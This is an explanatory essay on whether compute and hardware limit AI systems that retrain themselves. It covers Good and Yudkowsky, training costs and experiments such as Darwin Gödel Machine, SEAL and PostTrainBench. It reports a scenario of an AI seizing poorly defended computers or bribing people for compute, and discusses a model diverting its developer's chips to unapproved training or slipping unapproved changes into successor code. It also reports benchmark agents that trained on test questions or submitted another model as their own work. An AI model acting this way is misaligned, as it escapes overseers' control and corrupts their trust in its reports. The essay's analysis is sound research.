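# Compute and hardware as limits on AI systems that would retrain or modify themselves

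## The argument from compute and the background it needs

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make still better ones. In its most autonomous form, one system would do all the work, either by retraining itself or by designing and training its own successor. The idea is more than sixty years old, but AI companies now discuss it as a practical prospect. Der Spiegel (2026) quoted the AI developer Anthropic as saying that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared."

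One common reason to doubt that an AI system could retrain or modify itself is compute, meaning both the computation used to train or run a model and the machines that supply it. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of compute, on scarce chips in data centres that people build, power and control. If a model needs all of that to change itself, whoever controls the chips seems to control whether it can.

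### Good, Yudkowsky and the place of hardware

The idea of an AI that builds better AI goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

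Good expected the first such machine to be very expensive. He estimated that, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of all the neurons in a brain. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise before the machine was built. He also thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

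Good did not treat hardware as a limit on the machine once it existed. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its own job. He thought this would be no great obstacle, since the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment." He did not explain in this remark how the machine would acquire the equipment, the step that people who stress compute now dispute.

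The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea further in a chapter on AI for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008) and in blog posts debating the economist Robin Hanson late that year. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects those posts. In it, Yudkowsky defines recursive self-improvement narrowly, as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. For example, somebody might ask an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories, which the AI would treat as an ordinary programming problem. If it finds a better method than its own, it can install that method in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

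Yudkowsky used a bond to show what the loop changes. An investor who spends the interest every year collects the same amount *m* each time, so the total after *t* years is *y = m·t*, a straight line. An investor who reinvests the interest in more bonds earns in proportion to the total so far. The equation becomes *dy/dt = m·y*, and starting from one unit, the solution is exponential growth, *y = e^(m·t)*. He did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI with equations this simple. He expected such a loop either to accelerate rapidly or to die out, and thought a steady pace in between was unlikely. One of his examples of a loop dying out was EURISKO, an early program that modified some of its own rules of thumb, improved for a while and then stopped improving. Another was a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), which may speed itself up by rewriting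 itself once but then has nothing further to gain.

Compute plays a small part in Yudkowsky's argument. He called hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor here", and in a comment he guessed, without real numbers, that a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of the day, perhaps even on one from 1996. In the story, an AI running on a thousand processors works out that its planned improvements will take fifty years, so it gets more computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky thought there might also be legal ways to get a lot of computing power quickly.

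Hanson objected that when manufacturing is less local, an AI will find it harder to build the equipment it needs without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with somewhat more than human social skill could come up with excuses or bribes to cover nearly anything. They were discussing nanotechnology and mail-order proteins, not data centres. But the same disagreement, over whether the size and visibility of the physical world would stop an AI that can exploit the weakness of the people guarding it, returns whenever someone asks whether a model could get the use of other people's chips.

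The assumption that computing power would be plentiful lasted for some years. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes a possible "computing overhang", in which the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find while computers keep getting cheaper, so that a great deal of cheap computing power is available to run the algorithms once somebody finds them. On that view, software is the scarce resource. AI developers have since improved their models largely by using more computation, and the objection from compute belongs to this later period.

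### How developers make a model today

A present-day language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how it responds to a given input. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, which leaves the weights unchanged. People use inference when they chat with a model or have it work on a piece of software.

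Yudkowsky's picture of a program editing its own algorithms fits neural networks awkwardly. The code that runs a neural network is fairly short, and most of what the model can do is stored in its weights, which no programmer wrote. The usual way to get better weights is through training.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, describes the standard sequence of training stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a large body of data that people have produced, mostly text in the case of language models. Several rounds of post-training follow, some with worked examples and some with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program rewards success. The result is a model with frozen weights. Post-training used to take the smaller share of the compute, but Genewein and colleagues report that in the past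 year it has begun to match and even overtake pretraining. A model that skipped pretraining and only trained itself further could therefore still need a lot of compute.

The same report lists ways of getting more out of a model after its weights are frozen. Developers can connect it to stores of documents, give it tools such as a code interpreter, or let it reason longer before it answers. A model's scaffold is the prompts, memory, tools and surrounding code that turn it into an agent, and a better scaffold can improve results without further training.

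Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the total work in a run, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The main processor in an ordinary computer handles many kinds of task but does this arithmetic relatively slowly, so developers train large models on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU) and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

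Nobody trains a leading model on one accelerator, because it would take far too long. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run needs 10^26 FLOP and a chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second. One chip would need 10^11 seconds, or roughly 3,200 years. A hundred thousand chips would finish in about twelve days if they never had to wait for one another. In practice they do wait, because each chip needs results from others before it can continue. Developers therefore join accelerators through very fast connections into a cluster, which works on the run as if it were one machine. A large cluster fills a data centre and needs its own supply of power and cooling.

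### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument from compute runs as follows.

1. A model becomes much more capable only through further training, or when a newly trained model replaces it.
2. Such training takes very large amounts of compute.
3. That compute is expensive and runs on specialised hardware, and people manage it.
4. A model cannot obtain or direct that compute without those people.

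Therefore a model cannot retrain itself autonomously.

If the premises are all true, they support a narrower claim than the conclusion, namely that a model cannot carry out the training that would make it *much* more capable without people. Premise 1 is about becoming much more capable, and premise 2 is about the training this requires. A model might still retrain itself in some minor way, for a small gain or none, and premise 2 would not apply. The narrower claim is still important because Good and Yudkowsky had large gains in mind.

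"Autonomously" also needs a definition. Under a very strict one, a model retrains itself autonomously only if no human contributes anything, even by replacing a failed cable. The argument then succeeds almost trivially, as would a similar argument about any software that runs on a computer somebody else maintains. Under a more useful definition, the model starts and directs the training, and people may still supply electricity and spare parts without having decided that the training should take place. The argument is worth having under this second definition, though it is much harder to win.

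The difficulty is that premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 3, which is hard to dispute as a description of the present. A company can own a cluster, pay for its power and employ its staff, and still let software decide which jobs run on the chips. Obtaining compute is also different from directing it. A model outside any data centre would have to obtain compute by money, theft or persuasion, but for a model that already works on its developer's cluster, with permission to launch training jobs, the only issue is whether it could direct the chips to a purpose that nobody approved.

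Premises 1 and 2 also have weak points. Better scaffolds somewhat weaken premise 1, since they raise performance without changing the weights. Premise 2 may not stay true, since Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by about a factor of three each year. The amount needed may be out of reach now but not later.

### Ability, access and acceleration

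Discussions of self-improving AI often conflate three questions: whether a model could do the technical work of training a better model, whether it could get the compute, and whether progress would speed up if it did both. Compute affects the answer to each question differently.

The question of ability is whether an AI has the skill to write training code, prepare data, choose which experiments to run and notice when a run has gone wrong. The four premises do not cover this. An AI could have these skills but no chips, or have a whole cluster and waste it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that AI's ability to assist research does not establish that better AI will keep strengthening the assistance, or that the process could sustain itself with little human direction. They also point out that recursive improvement need not mean one AI rewriting itself,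 because AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure can form the loop together.

Access to compute is what the argument is really about, and premise 4 is where it takes its stand.

The best-known objections from compute concern acceleration, which is a separate matter. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research called limited compute "the strongest objection" to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without additional hardware. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training-data company Mechanize, told Transformer that automating the research effort would be useful but would not by itself bring enormous progress. Neither was arguing that people would withhold chips from the AI. In Davidson's scenario, companies deliberately run thousands or millions of AI researchers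 on their own machines. Even if a company willingly gives them all its compute, the limited supply for testing ideas and training new models still limits progress.

So the two questions can have different answers. An AI that copied itself to rented chips and trained the copy a little further, without anyone's approval, would refute the claim that models cannot retrain themselves, even if nothing dramatic followed. A company that gave its AI systems every chip it owned might see very rapid progress, yet premise 4 would still be true because people would have supplied the compute on purpose. The second case is more serious for anyone worried about the speed of AI development, and the argument from compute does not rule it out. Whether progress would accelerate is unsettled. Yudkowsky himself, returning to the subject in 2013, called the growth rate of a mind that reinvests its own improvements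 an open problem.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as a model modifying itself, which is discussed next. Premise 2 depends on the cost of a full training run and on how quickly the cost of a given capability falls. Premise 3 depends on the need for specialised hardware, and premise 4 on the people who run the data centres and on what a model could do without its developer's compute. Compute forecasts are relevant to how long premises 2 and 3 will hold. The sections on fixed compute and on training time cover acceleration.

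## What counts as a model modifying itself

Premise 1 is that a model becomes much more capable only through further training, or when a newly trained model replaces it. Testing this requires some agreement on which changes count as changes to a model, but researchers use the term "self-improvement" loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found the term applied to a model that revises its own draft, a model that trains on data it wrote, an agent that rewrites its own code and a system that does AI research.

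*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit broadly, as an executable procedure that specifies how a system will modify itself so that its future version does better at some task. The procedure might collect data and update the weights, change how the model behaves when it runs, or improve the scaffold. This definition covers both adding a line to a prompt and running a training job that occupies a data centre for months. The two require very different amounts of compute, so they need to be considered separately when discussing compute limits.

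### Four kinds of change

A model can change its scaffold without changing its weights. It can train an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones. It can update all its weights through further post-training. Or it can pretrain a successor, which is a new network trained from random weights.

| Kind of change | What changes | What persists | Rough compute |
|---|---|---|---|
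| Scaffold | Prompts, memory, tools and code | The edited files, until someone removes them | Inference only, no training |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | A small file that works only with the original model | Minutes to hours on one or a few accelerators |
| Post-training all the weights | Every weight in the model | A complete new set of weights | Hours on one accelerator for a small model; a large cluster for a leading one |
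| Pretraining a successor | The whole network, perhaps including its design | A new model | Weeks or months on a large cluster for a leading model |

The table does not include models that reread and correct their answers, because a correction improves one answer and does not carry over to the next task unless something stores it.

The order in the table is only a rough guide to how much compute each method uses. A long search for a better scaffold can use more compute than a short training run, because the model has to try every candidate on many tasks. Genewein and colleagues report that post-training a leading model can now take as much compute as pretraining it.

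### Changing the scaffold

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical AI, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues argued that such proofs are impossible in practice. They built a system that makes the change first and then tests whether it helped.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model work on software through two tools. One tool runs commands. The other views files and can edit them only by overwriting the whole file. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following loop:

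1. It picks a parent agent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, chooses one improvement and writes it up as a programming task.
3. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out that task on its own code, which produces a child agent.
4. The system tests the child on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

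Agents that score well and have few children are more likely to be chosen as parents. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its selection weight is *1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)*. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children its weight falls to 0.1, about twice that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks. Weak agents can therefore still be chosen, and Zhang and colleagues found that two ancestors of their best agent scored worse than their own parents.

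The loop ran 80 times for each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes behind these gains were ordinary engineering, such as a tool that replaces one passage of a file and a rule to try again if the first attempt changed only test files. Many modifications failed outright, and only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run could still edit code.

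A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, nearly all of it for inference. The loop did not change the models' weights. The agents also could not change the loop itself, because Zhang and colleagues fixed the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

The SWE-bench result looks less dramatic next to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent with a human-built scaffold, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude. So the search made up for a deliberately simple starting scaffold and raised performance to a level the model could already reach with good tools.

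Zhang and colleagues also tested other models in the starting scaffold and in the best scaffold from each run. Their results bear directly on premise 1 because they can be used to compare improving the scaffold with replacing the model.

| Benchmark | Model inside the scaffold | Starting scaffold | Best scaffold found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
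| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor in the starting scaffold did not raise the score, while the better scaffold raised the old model's score by 30 points and the new one's by 40. On Polyglot it was nearly the reverse. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the score to 32.0%, slightly above what o3-mini reached after the whole search, and the new scaffold then added little more than one point for either Claude model. A better scaffold helps much more when the old one hindered the model. This probably explains the difference, because SWE-bench tasks often require small edits to several large files, which is awkward for an agent that has to overwrite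 whole files, whereas Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools during a software task. Such a change can be small, as Live-SWE-Agent needs no archive and no separate search before the work begins.

### Training a small adapter

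Most of a language model's weights are stored in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W* to get its output. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67.1 million weights, and full training may adjust all of them.

The usual kind of adapter, a low-rank adapter (LoRA), leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses *W + BA*. With a rank of 16, *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 weights, or 0.39% of the number in *W*. The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, but it can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. This is often enough to teach a model a format, a style or a narrow skill.

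An adapter reduces computation by much less than a reader might expect from the 0.39% figure. When a model processes a token (a short piece of text), each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network, using about 2 more FLOP per weight to pass the error back to earlier layers and another 2 to calculate how the weight should change, for a total of about 6. An adapter avoids only the last of these steps for the original weights, so training still takes about 4 FLOP per original weight, plus a little for the adapter. The machine must also hold the full model in memory throughout. The adapter saves more on the additional memory that full training needs, which affects the choice of hardware.

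Adapters take little compute to train mainly because people use little data. Training one for a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens would take roughly 4 × 70 billion × 10 million, or 2.8 × 10^18, FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second could do that in 47 minutes at full speed, which real training does not reach. The adapter is small enough to copy easily, and an operator can remove it to get the original model back.

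*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that uses adapters to let a model influence its own training. In the inner loop, the model reads new material and writes a self-edit, which contains training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). A program then trains an adapter as the self-edit specifies and tests the updated model. In the outer loop, the program trains the model to write more self-edits like those that led to better results.

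One experiment tested whether the model could absorb facts from a passage. The model wrote a list of the passage's implications, trained on the list, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model learned more from its own data than from data written by the larger GPT-4.1.

The other experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A model with about one billion weights chose from a menu of ways to make extra examples, such as rotating or reflecting the given ones, and also set the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. After the outer loop had trained the model, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, against 20% before that training and 0% with no adapter. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for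 each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that this model could solve with the best known settings, and those human-designed settings still did better than SEAL.

SEAL is closer to self-retraining than the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the weights that change belong to the model that wrote the self-edit. But the researchers started the training, defined success, and wrote the program that applied the updates. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies* points out that SEAL restricts the model to supplying data and settings for a fixed update procedure, a small part of what a self-edit could be. The compute for even small updates adds up when a method needs many of them. The ARC experiment tried 15 self-edits on each of 11 training puzzles, or 165 short training runs for a single pass.

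### Post-training all the weights

To retrain a model without help, an agent would have to run the whole process, including finding data, writing the training code, noticing failures and deciding when to stop. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PostTrainBench*. They gave each agent a base model, one that has only been pretrained, and told it to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark. The agent had internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100, a common accelerator for AI work. It received no training data, starter code or method, and nobody helped during the run.

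The experiments paired each of four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 combinations. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing correct instructions to other software), creative writing and health advice. Agents could train adapters or all the weights. GPT-5.3 Codex nearly always chose adapters, while Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights about two-thirds of the time.

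The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which ordinary post-training raises scores less. If the developer's own post-trained models average *s* on a benchmark and the base models average *b*, the weight is proportional to *1/(s − b)*. The gap is 83.5 points for function calling and 27.5 for competition mathematics, so a point gained in competition mathematics counts about three times as much as a point gained in function calling.

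In the March 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, at 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% before any training, and their developers' post-trained versions scored 51.1%. The paper's abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, raises the best agent's score to 27.9% and leaves the 51.1% unchanged. Later agents have not obviously closed the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 26.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 with one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, which scored 4.5% untrained. With another, SmolLM3-3B, it reports 20.5% for an agent running on Grok 4.5, against 46.6% for the official version. Each of these figures covers a single base model, so they are not directly comparable with the overall scores.

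Most of the improvement over 7.5% is less impressive than it looks, because base models often produce the right answer in the wrong form. Rank and colleagues found that the base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt contained a few worked examples and left out the usual chat format. Changing the prompt alone achieved about two-thirds of the gain that Opus 4.6 achieved by training in the March version. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, but they think approaching 50% will probably require harder methods, such as learning from a stronger model or reinforcement learning.

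The agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scores 67%. An agent also brought SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, against 84% for the official version. The developers had used far more compute, but they wanted a model that was good at many things, whereas an agent training a model for one test can ignore its other abilities.

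Ten hours on one H100 allows at most about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one part in three million of the 10^26 FLOP used earlier to illustrate a large training run. Rank and colleagues put the rental cost at no more than about $30 for each combination. Even with so little compute, agents often did not run short of it. Opus 4.5 improved little after the first five hours, and many agents stopped well before the limit. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before using ten. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the limit, but for most of the others, knowing what to do next seems to have been a tighter constraint than compute.

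Scores also depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in an open-source one, practically no better than leaving the base models as they were. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore records the scaffold alongside each score when it charts results from the project's public leaderboard.

Some agents cheated. In the March version, an AI judge flagged Opus 4.6 for contamination 12 times in 84 runs, mostly for training on test questions. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train one base model and then submitted the developer's finished version as its own work. Runs the judge caught received the base model's score, but the judge may have missed others, so the averages could be slightly too high.

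Training a model by reinforcement learning appears to be harder for agents than training it to imitate worked examples. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent raised a model's score from 5.97 to 93.28 by first training it on examples and then letting it practise. On an information-search task, the gain was 2.75 points, which is within measurement noise. ALFWorld was the only one of six tasks on which practice of this kind gave the best final result.

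None of these agents trained itself. Claude Opus 4.6 ran on its developer's servers and used the H100 remotely to train a small, much weaker model. To train itself, Opus would need access to its own weights and enough accelerators to hold and train them. It would also face a harder problem than any in the benchmark, because it would have to find something that its developer's post-training missed. The benchmark agents were bringing weak models towards a level that others had already reached, with known methods and public data.

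### Hard cases

Suppose an agent keeps a file of notes, which its scaffold loads at the start of each session, and adds a warning about a mistake it has just made. It will probably behave differently in the next session. If "agent" means the model together with its scaffold, the agent has changed, though the model still has the same weights. This scaffold change takes almost no compute. It lasts as long as the file does, and it doesn't affect other agents running on the same model unless they read the file too.

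Fine-tuning a copy of its own weights, which means training the copy further, can reasonably be counted as self-retraining, even though the agent's original weights stay unchanged and it has not literally modified itself. The training takes the same amount of compute whether the new weights overwrite the old ones or are saved separately. The difference matters afterwards, because a separate copy has no effect until someone or something runs it.

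A related case is an agent that trains a small open model for one narrow job and then calls it as a tool. This training improves the agent's scaffold but leaves its own weights unchanged. PostTrainBench suggests that agents can already do this for jobs that are as testable as function calling. The training could cost as little as $30 in GPU time and would not require access to the agent's own weights.

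The hardest case to classify is a model that writes code for its developer's next model. It helps build its own replacement, which may be far more capable. If people decide to build the new model, approve the code and start the run, this is assisted development rather than successor training, because the old model has not started or directed anything. In practice there is a range between the two. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish systems in which a person reviews every change, systems in which automatic tests judge the changes while people audit the outcome, and systems with no human review. They place nearly all the work they surveyed in the second group. As people review less, it becomes harder to say that they are directing the work. A model might also slip an unapproved change into the training code. It would then influence its successor without obtaining any compute, because people would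 have supplied all of it for their own purposes.

### What cheap changes have improved

Chen, Wang and Qu cite a finding by Snell and colleagues that using more compute to revise drafts and search among alternatives while a model answers can improve performance more than using it on a larger model. To that extent, inference can substitute for training, which counts against premise 1 more directly than anything above.

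Self-improvement works best when there is an external way to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The same survey describes a finding by Huang and colleagues that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. It also describes a study of literary translation in which repeated revision improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original. All the successful experiments described above had an external check. The Darwin Gödel Machine had software tests, SEAL had questions with known answers, and the agents in PostTrainBench could run an evaluation any number of times. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model has become better at choosing research problems, so these methods have little feedback to use there.

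The evidence for compounding, in which each improvement makes the next one easier, is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues reran their search with the original agent making every modification, and it reached 39.0% on SWE-bench instead of 50.0%. This suggests that agents with better scaffolds were also better at improving scaffolds, at least over 80 rounds. Removing the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest version, lowered the score to 23.0%. Much of the success therefore came from keeping many versions available to build on, which has little to do with an agent becoming better at changing itself. PostTrainBench cannot show compounding because the model that improves is never the one that does the training.

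Premise 1 is false if "much more capable" means much better at a particular kind of task, since changing the scaffold more than doubled one model's score on SWE-bench and tripled another's. The premise is much more plausible if the phrase means more capable in general, as a new generation of models usually is, because no experiment here produced that kind of gain with little compute. Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and stronger models may gain more from the same methods. But Zhang and colleagues regard their system as limited by the model inside it. They write that the natural next step is to let the agent rewrite its own training script and update that model, which they left for later because training such models takes so much compute.

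## What a full training run costs

Premise 2 is that making a model much more capable takes very large amounts of compute. Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model, the amount of training data and the price of chips. Training a leading model from scratch costs somewhere between several hundred million dollars and a few billion. The range is wide partly because people count different expenses as part of the cost, and some of those expenses would not apply to a model that retrained itself.

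### Counting the operations

Training that changes all of a model's weights takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, as the discussion of adapters explained. Multiplying this by the size of the model and the amount of data gives the usual rule:

*C ≈ 6 · N · D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of weights (also called parameters) and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and processed about 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

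The rule is for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Unused weights add no arithmetic, so *N* becomes the number of active weights. For example, training a model that has a trillion weights and uses 50 billion of them for each token takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP on 20 trillion tokens, a twentieth of what a dense model of the same total size would need. The cluster still has to hold all trillion weights in memory, so the hardware needed doesn't fall as much as the arithmetic does.

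Both versions of the rule are approximate. They leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which is minor for short texts but grows with length.

### From operations to money

To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

*cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

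Peak speed is the most FLOP per second a chip can perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, which is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

For a realistic size of run, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question for forecasters, gives Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI put it at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 and the largest known run in September 2025. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a common 16-bit number format. Assume that it achieves 4 × 10^14, or 40% of the peak. The sum then goes as follows:

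1. 5 × 10^26 FLOP divided by 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second is 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds.
2. That is about 347 million chip-hours.
3. On 100,000 chips, the run takes about 3,470 hours, or 145 days.
4. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $700 million.

Two dollars an hour is now too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. The run would cost about $950 million at the first price and $1.2 billion at the second. EconoTimes does not name the index behind either figure, so the prices are only a rough guide, but other evidence also suggests that rents have risen. In Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reports that H100 rents are up 35% since January, although a chip normally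 gets cheaper to rent as it ages.

The assumed utilisation affects the cost at least as much as the price per chip-hour does. Denain and Wu assume between 15% and 35% for pretraining on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. At 25%, the Grok 4-sized run would take 562 million chip-hours and cost about $1.5 billion at $2.74 per chip-hour. The developers of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, achieved 48% on an older chip. Cost is also proportional to the size of the run, so 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in the RAND question, would cost twice as much as Grok 4's 5 × 10^26.

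### Reinforcement learning costs more per operation

The calculation so far has treated all FLOP alike, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning usually costs more than a FLOP of pretraining. The model must first generate its attempts at a task, which takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token on top of the 6 for training. If the program generates four attempts of equal length and trains on only one, it uses 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 FLOP per weight for every token the model learns from.

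Chips are also less busy during generation, because a model writes its answer one token at a time, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning. They give a range of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, so they evidently do not know the figure precisely.

This makes a large difference if reinforcement learning takes much of the run's compute, as it may now that post-training rivals pretraining. Suppose that half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP goes to pretraining at 40% utilisation and half to reinforcement learning. The table shows the result at $2.74 per chip-hour for two of the reinforcement learning utilisation rates that Denain and Wu consider.

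| Utilisation in reinforcement learning | Chip-hours for pretraining | Chip-hours for reinforcement learning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 174 million | 351 million | $1.4 billion |
| 10% | 174 million | 702 million | $2.4 billion |

A model that retrained itself by reinforcement learning could start from its existing weights and skip pretraining. In this example, that would save half of the FLOP, but only a third of the money if the reinforcement learning ran at 20% utilisation, and a fifth at 10%. Large-scale retraining would therefore still be expensive. A short round of reinforcement learning would cost far less but would probably achieve less.

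### Depreciation, rental and purchase

Estimates of a model's training cost can differ by a factor of ten or more even when they are based on the same number of chip-hours. Some count the depreciation of the developer's own chips during the run, some count what it would have cost to rent the same hours, and others count the price of the whole cluster.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, set out a method for each. For depreciation, they begin with the price of the chip and add its share of the server and the network. The server multiplies the price by about 1.64, and the network multiplies the result by 1.23. They then assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve in performance per dollar, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. On that assumption a chip is worth about 72% of its original price after one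 year and 52% after two. The run is charged only for the value lost while it uses the chips:

*cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10*

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32. If each H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and all the chips are new, the 347 million chip-hours of the Grok 4-sized run cause about $510 million of depreciation. Electricity adds only about $28 million if each chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling, at eight cents per kilowatt-hour.

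| Measure | What it counts | The 5 × 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation and electricity | Value lost by owned hardware during the run, plus power | About $540 million |
| Rental | The market price of the same chip-hours | About $950 million |
| Purchase | The full price of 100,000 chips with servers and network | About $4 billion |

The purchase figure depends on the assumed $40,000, but it is at least the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. A tenth of such a data centre would cost $3.8 billion and could power somewhat fewer than 100,000 H100s.

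Cottier and colleagues found similar gaps between the measures for real models. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, they estimated $40 million for depreciation and electricity but $800 million to buy the hardware. On average, renting cost about twice as much as depreciation. The ratio of purchase price to depreciation depends on the length of the run, because a cluster keeps nearly all its value after a month of training.

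Depreciation can be a poor guide to cost when chips are scarce. H100s came onto the market in 2022, so by this method the oldest have lost almost three-quarters of their value. A run on those chips would cost about $140 million plus electricity, but the owner could rent out the same hours for $950 million. Asianet Newsable reports that every GPU model in Andreessen Horowitz's data rents for 9% to 143% more than steady depreciation over six years would predict. An owner who uses the chips for training gives up that rent, which is a real cost.

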